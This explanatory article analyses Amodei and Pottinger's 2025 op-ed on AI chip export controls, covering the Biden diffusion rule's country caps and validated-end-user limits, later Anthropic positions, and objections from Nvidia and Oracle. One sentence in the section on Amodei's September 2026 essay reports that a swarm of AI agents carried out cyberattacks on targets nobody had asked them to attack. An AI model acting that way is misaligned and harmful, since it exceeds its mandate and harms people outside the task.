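# Amodei and Pottinger's 2025 Wall Street Journal op-ed on AI chip export controls

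## Background: chip controls and the draft diffusion rule in January 2025

In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger urged the incoming Trump administration to keep AI chips out of China and to stop Chinese firms from using them through data centers in other countries. The Wall Street Journal published the op-ed online on January 6, 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump's second inauguration, and in print the next day. Amodei is chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. Pottinger was deputy national security adviser from 2019 to 2021 and by 2025 chaired the China program at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank.

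An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that performs the calculations needed to train and run AI models. An export control forbids sending a product or technology abroad or requires a government license to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. It had restricted AI chip exports to China since 2022, and in January 2025 it was about to extend license requirements worldwide. Amodei and Pottinger's op-ed was part of the debate over that plan, though it did not mention the plan by name.

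### Why chips, and what Washington already controlled

Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of AI chips in one cluster. Chips are also one of the few things a government can restrict to slow a rival's AI development. Basic model designs and code are often public, and a thief can copy a finished model's weights, the numerical values it learns in training, and send them anywhere at once. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects that few firms can supply. Nvidia, in California, designs the leading ones, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them with machines from a small group of American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) lists four "chokepoints" in this supply chain where the United States and its allies held a technological lead: the chips, the equipment for making them, the parts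 for that equipment, and the design software.

Amodei and Pottinger date the ban on high-end chips to the first Trump term, which is not quite accurate. The restrictions in those years applied to chip-making equipment and to particular companies such as Huawei. Controls on AI chips as a class began in October 2022, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Exporters then needed a license to send China advanced chips, computers containing them, or the equipment to produce them, and the bureau also controlled items for Chinese supercomputers. It said it was concerned that China's military and intelligence services would use the chips for weapons design, faster military decisions and mass surveillance.

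A year later, in a second *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS rewrote the performance threshold and extended licensing to much of the Middle East and Central Asia. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes this extension partly to officials' worries about diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a buyer or country not allowed to have them. Licensing also now covered buyers anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent company was in China or another country under a US arms embargo. In October 2024 BIS opened its "validated end user" program to data centers, so operators that won approval in advance and accepted security conditions could receive controlled chips without a separate license for each shipment. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on.

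Chinese firms could still obtain or use the chips outside China. BIS cited credible reports that Chinese companies were buying them through subsidiaries in countries where no general license requirement applied. Since October 2023, a buyer with a Chinese parent had needed a license wherever it was located, so these subsidiaries would normally have had to hide their ownership. Amodei and Pottinger mention shell companies. Chinese developers could also rent chips in foreign data centers and use them over a network, without importing any or hiding who they were. Gibson Dunn's lawyers describe this remote access as a loophole that had troubled officials for several years. The Carnegie Endowment also notes that smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia after BIS tightened licensing in the Middle East and Central Asia.

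### The draft and the op-ed

The Biden administration responded with the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", or diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. Drafts were circulating by mid-December 2024. On December 19, Ken Glueck, an executive vice president of the software and cloud company Oracle, attacked one in a company blog post, *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (Glueck, 2024). He described more than two hundred pages of regulation, with country quotas and a group of twenty favored countries. On January 5, in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025), he wrote that, as he understood the draft, it would take effect 60 days after publication. He predicted that it would push the rest of the world toward Chinese technology.

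Amodei and Pottinger's article appeared the following day. They addressed the objection that foreign customers would switch to Chinese chips, and attributed it to unnamed "skeptics of these restrictions". They did not mention Oracle or the draft rule, and nothing in the article shows whether they had read the draft.

BIS released the finished rule on January 13, a week after the op-ed and a week before the inauguration, and the Federal Register published it on January 15. The version BIS posted was 168 pages long. Poland and Switzerland were no longer on the favored list, which now had eighteen countries. The deadline for both compliance and public comments was May 15, 2025. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense in *White House tries to tighten AI export controls amidst industry outrage* that, as he understood it, the comment period was longer because of industry's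 concerns. The delay left the decision to Trump's appointees. On May 13, two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) requires a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, then relaxes that requirement depending on the country and the buyer.

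An exception removed the license requirement for the eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Taiwan. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described this as "no restrictions", but the legal text required buyers to sign a certification about resale and use. The exception also covered only companies whose headquarters and ultimate parent were both inside the group, so the German subsidiary of an Indian firm would not have qualified. BIS kept its strict controls on Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, and continued to presume that it would deny a license. The remaining countries, including Israel, India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and several members of NATO, formed a middle group subject to caps.

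Commentators often repeat Oracle's figures for the three groups, which come from a third post. In *America Last*, Glueck (2025) counted 18 favored countries, 23 barred ones and "143 or so" in between. The first number is right, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists 18 countries besides the United States. The second matches the current version of BIS's official table of country groups, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, which has 23 countries under arms embargo and lists Macau separately. (Gibson Dunn's list also has 23, but with Cyprus in place of Nicaragua.) BIS gave no number for the middle group. The United Nations has 193 members, and subtracting the United States, the 23 embargoed countries and the 17 allies that are members (Taiwan is not) leaves 152. Glueck's 143 is somewhat low, but not by enough to affect his argument.

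### The caps, in chips

BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP) rather than number of chips. A chip's TPP is its maximum theoretical speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Multiplying by bit length puts chips on the same scale whether they do low-precision arithmetic quickly or high-precision arithmetic slowly.

Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time, shows how it works. Nvidia rates the main data-center version at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and

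989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP.

With 8-bit numbers the chip runs twice as fast, at about 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 gives the same figure. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high using a technique that skips zeros in the data, but the regulatory measure excludes them. The new worldwide license requirement covered any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which is less than a third of the H100's, and some smaller chips with high performance for their area.

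Each country in the middle group could receive 790 million TPP in total from 2025 through 2027. Up to that point BIS would presume approval of license applications, and beyond it would deny them. Small orders were exempt: a single company could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, and according to the White House these chips did not count toward the country's cap. In H100s:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 per country

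26,900,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 1,700 per company per year

The White House gave the same two figures for "advanced GPUs", so the drafters evidently had the H100 or a very similar chip in mind. For a chip with twice the TPP, the cap would allow half as many units.

| Limit for the middle group | TPP | H100s, about |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exemption, per company per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
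| Country cap with a government-to-government agreement | 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National validated end user, per country, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, per country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

BIS described the exempt orders as well below what training the most advanced models requires, and the arithmetic supports this. The diffusion rule treated a model as advanced if its training took more than 10^26 operations. If an H100 sustains 40 percent of its rated 16-bit speed, a reasonable assumption for a large training run, 1,700 of them would need between four and five years to reach that threshold. A country's whole allocation of 50,000, in one cluster, would need about two months. The cap was therefore large enough for training an advanced model, but small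 for a country that wanted many data centers for many purposes, since it had to last three years and covered every buyer without special status.

### Validated end users and the 50/25/7 limits

Companies that wanted more chips had to become validated end users. The diffusion rule split the data-center program into national and universal status. A company from any country outside the arms-embargoed group could apply for national status, which let it build in one named country, up to the quarterly ceilings in the table. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set those ceilings to stay about twelve months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Companies from the United States and the eighteen allies could apply for universal status, a single approval for data centers in any country outside the embargoed group. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework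 for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, chips for companies with either status did not count against the host country's cap.

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archive copy of the operative text, includes the rule's security conditions in full. Operators had to meet the federal standard for cloud services that hold the government's most sensitive unclassified data, with a yearly outside audit. They had to vet staff, give BIS an inventory of their chips twice a year, and show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies. Server rooms could not have windows. An applicant for national status also had to explain how it could verify that the chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers. The deadline for the main physical, cyber and personnel standards was January 15, 2026, later than for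 the rest of the rule.

Universal status came with limits on location, which Glueck named the "50/25/7 percent" rule. Take an American cloud company with AI chips equal to one million H100s:

- It had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States.
- It could place at most 250,000 outside the United States and the eighteen allies.
- It could place at most 70,000 in any one country of the middle group.

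If it used the full 250,000 in the middle group, it had 250,000 left for all the allies together. Approved companies from allied countries faced the 25 and 7 percent limits but not the 50 percent limit.

Glueck divided 25 by 7 and concluded that the rule shrank 143 countries to about three and a half. That follows only if a company fills each country to its maximum. A company that placed 1 percent of its capacity in each of 25 countries would also have satisfied the limits. His calculation also ignores how much 7 percent could allow a large firm. The company in the example could put 70,000 H100s in a country whose own cap was 50,000, and a second approved company could do the same. The ceilings favored operators that already had large capacity at home.

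### Model weights and rented chips

The diffusion rule also put model weights under export control for the first time. It covered closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations. Sending such weights abroad would require a license, with an exception for companies from the United States and the eighteen allies if those companies stored the weights securely. Models with published weights were exempt, and so was any closed model less powerful than the best published one. No known open-weight model had passed 10^26 operations at the time, according to another law firm's summary, King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025).

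The same threshold limited how far the rule closed the rental gap. Allied buyers using the license exception, and validated end users everywhere, had to agree not to let any company from outside the allied group rent their chips to train a controlled model. This condition applied only to models above the threshold, and the rule expressly let validated end users rent out chips for running models. The text is therefore narrower than Gibson Dunn's description of it as a bar on renting AI computing power to users in the embargoed countries. A Chinese firm with no military or intelligence ties could still have rented foreign chips for a smaller training run without breaching that condition.

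## What Amodei and Pottinger argued

The op-ed runs to fewer than a thousand words, and Amodei and Pottinger leave some of their reasoning unstated. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. By 2027, AI from the leading labs will probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering.
2. The first countries to build such systems will gain a military and economic advantage, which will grow because gains in AI compound.
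3. Democracies should hold that advantage, since totalitarian governments would otherwise set the norms for using AI.
4. Training advanced models takes high-end chips, and the United States can deny those chips to China.
5. Existing controls have slowed China, but Chinese firms get around them through data centers in countries that can still import the chips.
6. The Trump administration should therefore close that route.

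The 2027 forecast makes the controls urgent. Export controls delay China, and the value of that delay depends on when powerful AI arrives. If it arrives while China is still short of good chips, the United States will build it first. If it takes thirty years, China may have built its own chip industry by then, and American firms will have given up sales for little strategic return. Amodei explained this timing a year later in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site, quoted him as saying that China was "several years behind" in producing leading chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building powerful AI would very likely fall within those years.

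An early lead matters more if it compounds, because otherwise a rival could soon catch up. Amodei and Pottinger wrote that whoever advanced most in the next four years, the length of the coming presidential term, would be much stronger for decades. They did not explain how the advantage would last that long. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, describes a mechanism. More compute lets a lab run more experiments, the experiments turn up better algorithms, and models that can do research help to build their successors. A lead in chips would then become a lead in methods too. Anthropic did not estimate the size of this effect.

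Amodei and Pottinger gave thin support for their claim that the controls "appear to have been effective." They cited one remark, by the head of a leading Chinese AI firm whom they did not name, that the chip embargo was his main obstacle. The remark is good evidence that chips were scarce at his company, but little evidence of how much better its models would have been with more of them.

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, made a fuller case for concentrating on chips in his December 2, 2025 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. He said that energy, talent and compute decide who leads in AI, and that China lagged meaningfully only in compute. China added more than 400 gigawatts of net generating capacity in 2024, over ten times the American figure, and it produces far more science and engineering graduates. Washington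 can do little about Chinese power stations or universities, so Chhabra called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant "controllable" factor, a narrower claim than saying that chips matter more than anything else.

A reader can share the op-ed's preference for democratic leadership in AI and still think chip controls are a poor way to pursue it.

### The four proposals

Amodei and Pottinger made these recommendations:

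1. A data center in a country that China might use to evade the controls should receive American AI chips on two conditions: it must meet "verifiable security standards" and promise not to help China's AI efforts.
2. The United States should track exports of AI hardware.
3. The largest and most critical AI data centers should stay in the United States and its closest partners.
4. Alongside the controls, the administration should promote AI at home. It should speed up data-center construction with better energy infrastructure and lighter regulation, assess the national-security threats of AI systems, including their possible use against Americans, and use AI in the federal government for both efficiency and defense.

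Amodei and Pottinger called the first item "one solution", which left room for others. They did not say which countries they meant, who would verify the standards, or what would count as helping China. Their tracking proposal is only one sentence long, and it could mean better paperwork or devices that report a chip's location. Trump had already promised faster construction during his campaign, and they welcomed that promise.

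Amodei and Pottinger's proposal differed from the diffusion rule in two ways that matter for the later dispute. They proposed conditions that a data center could meet and did not mention numerical caps on countries. Their condition on helping China was also broader than the rule's limit on rented chips, which applied only to very large training runs. Read literally, the condition would stop a foreign data center from renting any American chips to a Chinese AI developer.

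### Why they expected customers to stay with American chips

Amodei and Pottinger answered the objection that restricted customers would simply buy Chinese chips by arguing that American chips were better, so countries had a reason to accept American terms. They called Huawei's Ascend AI chips, China's best, "substantially less capable" than Nvidia's leading product. They also argued that China might be unable to make enough chips. They noted that no noteworthy cluster of Ascend chips existed outside China, and inferred that Huawei was struggling to supply even its home market. They quoted the chief executive of ASML, the Dutch company that is the largest maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, as saying that because of the restrictions on such equipment, China would "lag 10 to 15 years behind the West" in making the most advanced chips.

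The point about production is stronger than the one about quality. A worse chip can still sell if it is cheap or the only one available, but a manufacturer that cannot fill its domestic orders has little to export. However, the evidence for the shortage was weaker than it looks. The absence of Ascend clusters abroad could also reflect a lack of demand, since in January 2025 buyers in many countries could still import Nvidia's better chips without a license.

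The ASML estimate concerns manufacturing technology, and a ten-year lag there need not mean a ten-year lag in AI. A country can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them and more electricity, which China has in abundance. By December 2025 Anthropic was less confident in the equipment restrictions. Chhabra told the senators that they were "working but not well enough", because the United States and its allies had acted too slowly to prevent stockpiling. He considered equipment the most durable source of American leverage because it gives a country lasting production capacity, unlike a stock of smuggled chips.

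The reply also supports conditions on chip sales better than it supports caps. Superior chips give a country a reason to accept audits and security standards, but their quality doesn't help a country that has accepted every condition and still may not buy more.

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic reversed the objection by describing a hypothetical 2028 in which selling chips to China helps Huawei win foreign customers. In this scenario, data centers built by Huawei and Alibaba, another large Chinese technology company, have spread through poorer countries. They run on older Chinese chips, which China can spare because American chips, whether licensed, smuggled or rented abroad, meet part of its demand at home. Anthropic gave no figures for how much this would help Huawei. In describing the scenario, it also conceded that cheap and "good enough" hardware can win a market, a point the op-ed had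 played down.

### How the forecasts look in late 2026

The op-ed contains both predictions and descriptions of the situation in January 2025. The descriptions may be out of date now, even if they were right then.

| Claim | Kind |
|---|---|
| AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most scientific fields by 2027 | Forecast |
| Progress over four years shapes the decades after, because gains compound | Forecast |
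| China needs "years if not decades" to match US chips in quality and quantity | Forecast |
| China lags 10 to 15 years in high-end chip manufacturing | Forecast by ASML's chief executive |
| Ascend chips substantially less capable than Nvidia's best | Description of January 2025 |
| No noteworthy Ascend cluster outside China | Description of January 2025 |
| Chinese firms use shell companies and foreign data centers to evade controls | Description of January 2025 |
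| Controls have slowed China's AI development | Inference, backed by one executive's remark |

"By 2027" can mean the start or the end of that year. Amodei and Pottinger predicted that AI would not only be highly intelligent but also use a computer as a remote worker does and complete tasks that take people months or years, such as designing weapons or curing diseases.

The forecast looks close to right for work done on a computer. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now produced most of the code at the leading AI companies, though four years earlier they could hardly write one coherent line. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which selected partners received in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. According to Anthropic, the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month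 than in all of 2025. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI "is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain".

The claim about "most fields of science and engineering" is harder to judge, because no agreed test compares a model with Nobel laureates across all of them. Cures will take longer in any case. In the June essay, Amodei wrote that a drug candidate usually takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline, and he warned that AI could overload it with new candidates.

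Amodei's own forecast of when powerful AI will arrive has changed little. In June he expected "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase he also used in the op-ed, if the scaling trend continued for another year or two. That would be between mid-2027 and mid-2028. In a May paper, Anthropic likewise said it expects AI with transformative effects to have arrived by 2028. If those dates hold, the most powerful systems will arrive well within the period when the ASML chief expected China to be behind in chips, as the op-ed's argument requires.

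### What Amodei and Anthropic kept and what they added

Amodei and Anthropic later restated the argument without Pottinger as a co-author. They still held that chips are the best point of control and that China must not get them through other countries, but their emphasis shifted because American policy changed. In January 2025 Amodei and Pottinger could treat the ban on chip sales to China itself as settled and write about the ways around it, but by the end of the year Anthropic was defending the ban.

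In his December testimony, Chhabra praised the administration for refusing to export Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's newest generation, to China. He urged it to refuse the somewhat older and weaker H200-class chips as well, and said that relaxing the controls could come to look as foolish as admitting China to the World Trade Organization. President Trump allowed H200 sales anyway, in return for a quarter of the revenue. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision to sell advanced* (2026) reported that Amodei called this "a big mistake" at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 20, 2026, and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He gave the same reason as the op-ed, that the United States was many years ahead in making chips and would be handing over something China could not produce. He also repeated the op-ed's evidence, but cited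 several heads of Chinese AI companies, rather than one, as blaming the embargo for holding them back.

The op-ed dealt only with hardware, but Chhabra also asked Congress and the administration to consider restricting access to leading American AI models for companies headquartered in China. Anthropic had already changed its own terms in September 2025 to exclude any company, wherever located, with majority owners based in China or another region it restricts. Chhabra also complained that Chinese labs used distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic wrote much more about distillation in its May 2026 paper, where it accused the labs of distilling American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts and asked Congress to make clear that this is illegal.

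Anthropic's paper describes a large and growing American lead in compute, yet it puts the lead in model capability at only "at least several months", which is awkward for the original argument. Anthropic says Chinese labs make up the difference with smuggled chips, rented foreign data centers and distillation, and suggests that closing those routes might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. This explanation may well be correct, but it makes the argument hard to test, because Anthropic can count a wide gap as proof that the controls work and a narrow one as proof that they have loopholes. The company also has a commercial stake in stopping rivals from copying its models, though its ban on Chinese-owned customers costs it revenue.

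In the June essay, Amodei expanded the op-ed's idea of "closest partners" into a proposal for a formal coalition of democracies. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely with one another, deny both to adversaries, and attract other countries by making membership valuable. He backed two bills then pending in Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step.

A month later, Amodei (2026) responded in *Our position on open-weights models* to accusations that Anthropic wanted to ban US companies from using Chinese open-weight models in order to protect its business. American officials were reportedly considering such a ban. He wrote that the company had never advocated one. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or for repression. He considered it irrelevant to that fear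 whether American businesses used a Chinese model or whether its weights were public. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight*, reports that he instead wanted chip export controls, action against distillation and mandatory safety testing. This is consistent with the op-ed, which was about China's ability to build AI rather than Americans' access to Chinese models.

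The largest change came on September 12, 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and pace, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He still supported chip export controls. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes his request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". Amodei also wanted tougher action against smuggling and against Chinese firms' remote use of data centers in other countries.

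A call to slow down can be reconciled with an op-ed about winning a race because a country with a comfortable lead has room to be careful. Anthropic had already argued in its May paper that a close contest would push companies to release models without proper safety work. In September, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing could allow time for that work without giving up the American lead. In 2025 he had valued the chip advantage as a head start, and now it also made a slower pace possible.

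Amodei acknowledged that a worldwide slowdown needs China's agreement. In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States wants it while restricting China's compute. In his November follow-up, Amodei still wanted safety coordination to go ahead while the United States was "holding the line on export controls". He welcomed one modest example of the two existing together, a hotline that the White House had set up with China for reporting AI incidents.

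## The case against, and the evidence on the disputed points

The best-known objections to Amodei and Pottinger's position were not written as replies to their op-ed. Nvidia and Oracle attacked the diffusion rule. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, later argued with Amodei and Anthropic directly, and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding answered Anthropic's policy papers. An argument against country caps can be right without refuting the op-ed's own proposal, which was to offer chips in return for security conditions.

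### Would restricted customers buy Chinese chips?

Nvidia published its statement on January 13, 2025, the day BIS released the rule. Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, wrote that the rule would do nothing for American security and "threatens to squander America's hard-won technological advantage." Glueck, at Oracle, argued that the advantage would be lost because countries that cannot get enough American chips will buy elsewhere. He said Chinese chips are worse, but a buyer can make up for that by installing more of them, a principle he called "Mario's Law". Foreign orders would then bring in money that Beijing otherwise has to provide in subsidies. Huang told members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee that spring that Huawei was already building AI data centers in third countries, according to Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*.

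Few Ascend chips are known to have gone abroad in 2025. In May a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would install 3,000 of them by 2026, but her office withdrew the remarks the next day. The plan would have amounted to only 6 percent of the 50,000 H100s that Malaysia could have imported under the diffusion rule's cap. But this is weak evidence against Glueck's prediction, which was about countries that could not keep buying from Nvidia. Malaysia could keep buying because BIS never enforced the caps.

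Huawei's output is a better test, because a company cannot export chips it has not made. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year and that most or all would stay in China. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations projected that Huawei's total AI computing power would be about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and 4 percent in 2026. Huang disputes this. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that Huawei had just had a record year and had shipped "millions" of chips. He also said that the United States has a hundred times more compute than anywhere else, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that China has plenty of compute.

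Huang's stronger point was about electricity. China has so much of it, he argued, that it can simply run more chips of an older type. Figures in Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a submission to the Commerce Department, allow a rough check. Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second and draws 750 watts. Nvidia's GB200 performs 2,500 trillion and draws 1,200 watts. To match one GB200:

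2,500 ÷ 780 ≈ 3.2 Ascend chips

3.2 × 750 ≈ 2,400 watts, or twice the power

China can afford twice the power. It would have more trouble making three chips for every one of Nvidia's while its factories produce a small fraction of Nvidia's total. (The comparison also leaves out memory speed, where Patel thought the Chinese disadvantage might be larger still. Huang replied that Huawei is a networking company and can link many chips into one machine.)

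Epoch AI, a research group, found much the same at a single site in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026). It estimated that Huawei's complex in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Energy was abundant, so it attributed the difference to Huawei's much lower chip production and less efficient chips. Two data centers cannot represent their countries as a whole, but the shortage that Amodei and Pottinger inferred from thin evidence persisted nearly two years after the op-ed.

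Evidence from inside China supports the objection better. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero (Fortune, 2025), and Chinese developers have been moving to Huawei. The Chinese lab DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for one of its models, V4.1 Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Answering users' requests is easier than training a new model, but it is a step toward the outcome Huang told Patel he feared, in which leading open models run best on Chinese hardware. Huang was still defending licensed sales to China that month, arguing that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*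 (2026).

Much of the dispute depends on whether an Nvidia chip sold in China replaces a Huawei chip or adds to China's total. If Huawei already sells everything it can make, each Nvidia chip adds to the total. If Huawei's factories expand when orders rise, each Nvidia sale takes away some of the money for that expansion. Nvidia's chips could add to the total in the next few years and replace Huawei's later. When Patel made the case for "these few critical years", Huang answered that, if so, the world's models should be built on American technology during those years. That would help Nvidia keep its developers, but Huang agreed it would not by itself stop a Chinese lab from using a powerful model for cyberattacks. He recommended talks with China to address that risk.

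Patel also doubted that sales create loyalty. He pointed out that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China, and that Chinese firms built rival cars and phones anyway. Huang answered that half the world's AI developers are Chinese and that software written for one company's chips runs worse on another's. His argument has some merit, although the largest American labs run their models on several kinds of chip.

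### Can efficiency make up for weaker chips?

DeepSeek reported training its V3 model for $5.6 million, and in January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Many observers concluded that chip controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might even be speeding up China's progress, because scarcity pushed Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently.

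Glueck wrote that, according to initial reports, DeepSeek had built a current-generation model on previous-generation hardware. He concluded that customers cut off from American technology would have a Chinese alternative. But he called DeepSeek's work "far more evolutionary than revolutionary", believed the United States was still ahead, and suspected that DeepSeek had not told the whole story.

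Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, agreed that DeepSeek's advance was evolutionary and offered estimates in support. He guessed that the cost of training a model of given quality falls about fourfold a year. V3 came out roughly a year after comparable American models and was, by his estimate, about a factor of two behind them, so a training cost about eight times lower would be normal. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that meant $40 million, an eightfold reduction gives $5 million, close to what DeepSeek reported.

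That calculation depends mostly on the fourfold rate. In 2020, Amodei's team had published an estimate of 1.68-fold a year. At that rate, the same $40 million model would cost about $12 million a year later, and DeepSeek would have beaten the trend by a factor of two. Amodei chose the higher figure because the old one left out hardware improvements and progress had probably sped up, but he presented it as a guess.

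His other argument does not depend on the guess. The $5.6 million covered one training run. DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, perhaps a third to a half of what a major American lab had. Efficiency gains also do not reduce the demand for chips, because labs spend the savings on smarter models. If a new method doubles what every chip can do, a lab with 100,000 chips and a lab with 10,000 both double their effective compute, and the ratio stays at ten to one. Efficiency closes the gap only if the smaller lab finds more such methods than its rival or keeps them secret, and DeepSeek published its own.

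Amodei expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He argued that a country can hide the purchase of tens of thousands of chips, but hardly of millions. He did not think the controls had ever been meant to stop the smaller purchases.

Amodei's essay partly conflicts with the op-ed. He argued that controls had not forced DeepSeek to innovate, because the company was not "substantially more resource-constrained than US AI companies". But the op-ed's claim that controls worked rested on one Chinese executive's complaint about the embargo. In April 2025 Anthropic made the same claim, citing DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's remark that Chinese labs might need up to four times the compute for equal results. Both positions can be true if DeepSeek had enough chips for V3 but too few for later models. In that case,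 DeepSeek's early success is not evidence that the controls worked or that they failed.

Anthropic's submission also used data from Epoch AI on training compute. Since late 2021, American labs had increased the compute behind their models about fivefold a year and Chinese labs about threefold. Over three years, that difference compounds to a factor of 4.6. Anthropic read the gap in growth rates as a sign that controls had slowed China. But the Chinese slowdown began nearly a year before the first controls on AI chips were introduced in October 2022, so something else must explain at least its start.

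By late 2026, the best Chinese models were only months behind the leading models. AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In January 2025, Amodei had estimated that DeepSeek was seven to ten months behind.

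Nobody knows how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be without the controls, so a narrow gap doesn't show that they achieved little. Without them, Chinese labs might have caught up or taken the lead. Chinese labs also use American chips and distill American models, so their models don't show what they can do with Chinese chips alone. Raschka's comparison covers only public models, and the leading American labs have stronger ones they haven't released. A gap of a given number of months also matters more when models improve quickly, and measuring in months leaves out how many users or AI agents each country can serve at once. A wide gap would also be hard to interpret, because it might reflect only heavier American spending.

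### The burden on harmless uses and friendly countries

Glueck argued in his January 5 post that most AI chips abroad do ordinary work, such as detecting bank fraud, running hospital systems and powering features in business software. He said an American cloud company owns them and knows where they are. The data centers that could train a dangerous model, he wrote, hold hundreds of thousands of chips and "draw so much power you can see them from Mars." He wanted BIS to find out who owns and uses those few sites and to write rules only for them. He accepted controls on the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and on training the most advanced models.

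Friendly countries also had a grievance. Glueck complained that the rule put Israel in the same group as Yemen. He also found the security conditions unworkable abroad because they relied on a federal cloud standard that required data centers to be under US jurisdiction. BIS could have fixed that with an amendment. His objection to the percentage limits on cloud companies was more fundamental. He argued that a given number of chips in a foreign country is either dangerous or not, yet the limits let a company export more simply by installing more chips at home, even if those chips were for video games.

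That objection succeeds if the limits were meant to prevent diversion. But the Biden administration also wanted to keep frontier AI development in the United States and close allies while the rest of the world got the hardware it needed, according to Jake Sullivan, its national security adviser (Dangor, 2025, *Nvidia exec says the AI chipmaker ‘looks forward’ to Trump’s return*). A percentage limit serves that aim directly. It is fair to question whether a security agency should steer investment this way, which Glueck called market allocation.

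Nvidia complained, with some basis, that the rule covered technology found in gaming PCs. Its RTX 4090 gaming card performs about 330 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 5,300 TPP, just over the threshold of 4,800. But the exemption for small orders would have let a company import about 5,000 of these cards a year without a license.

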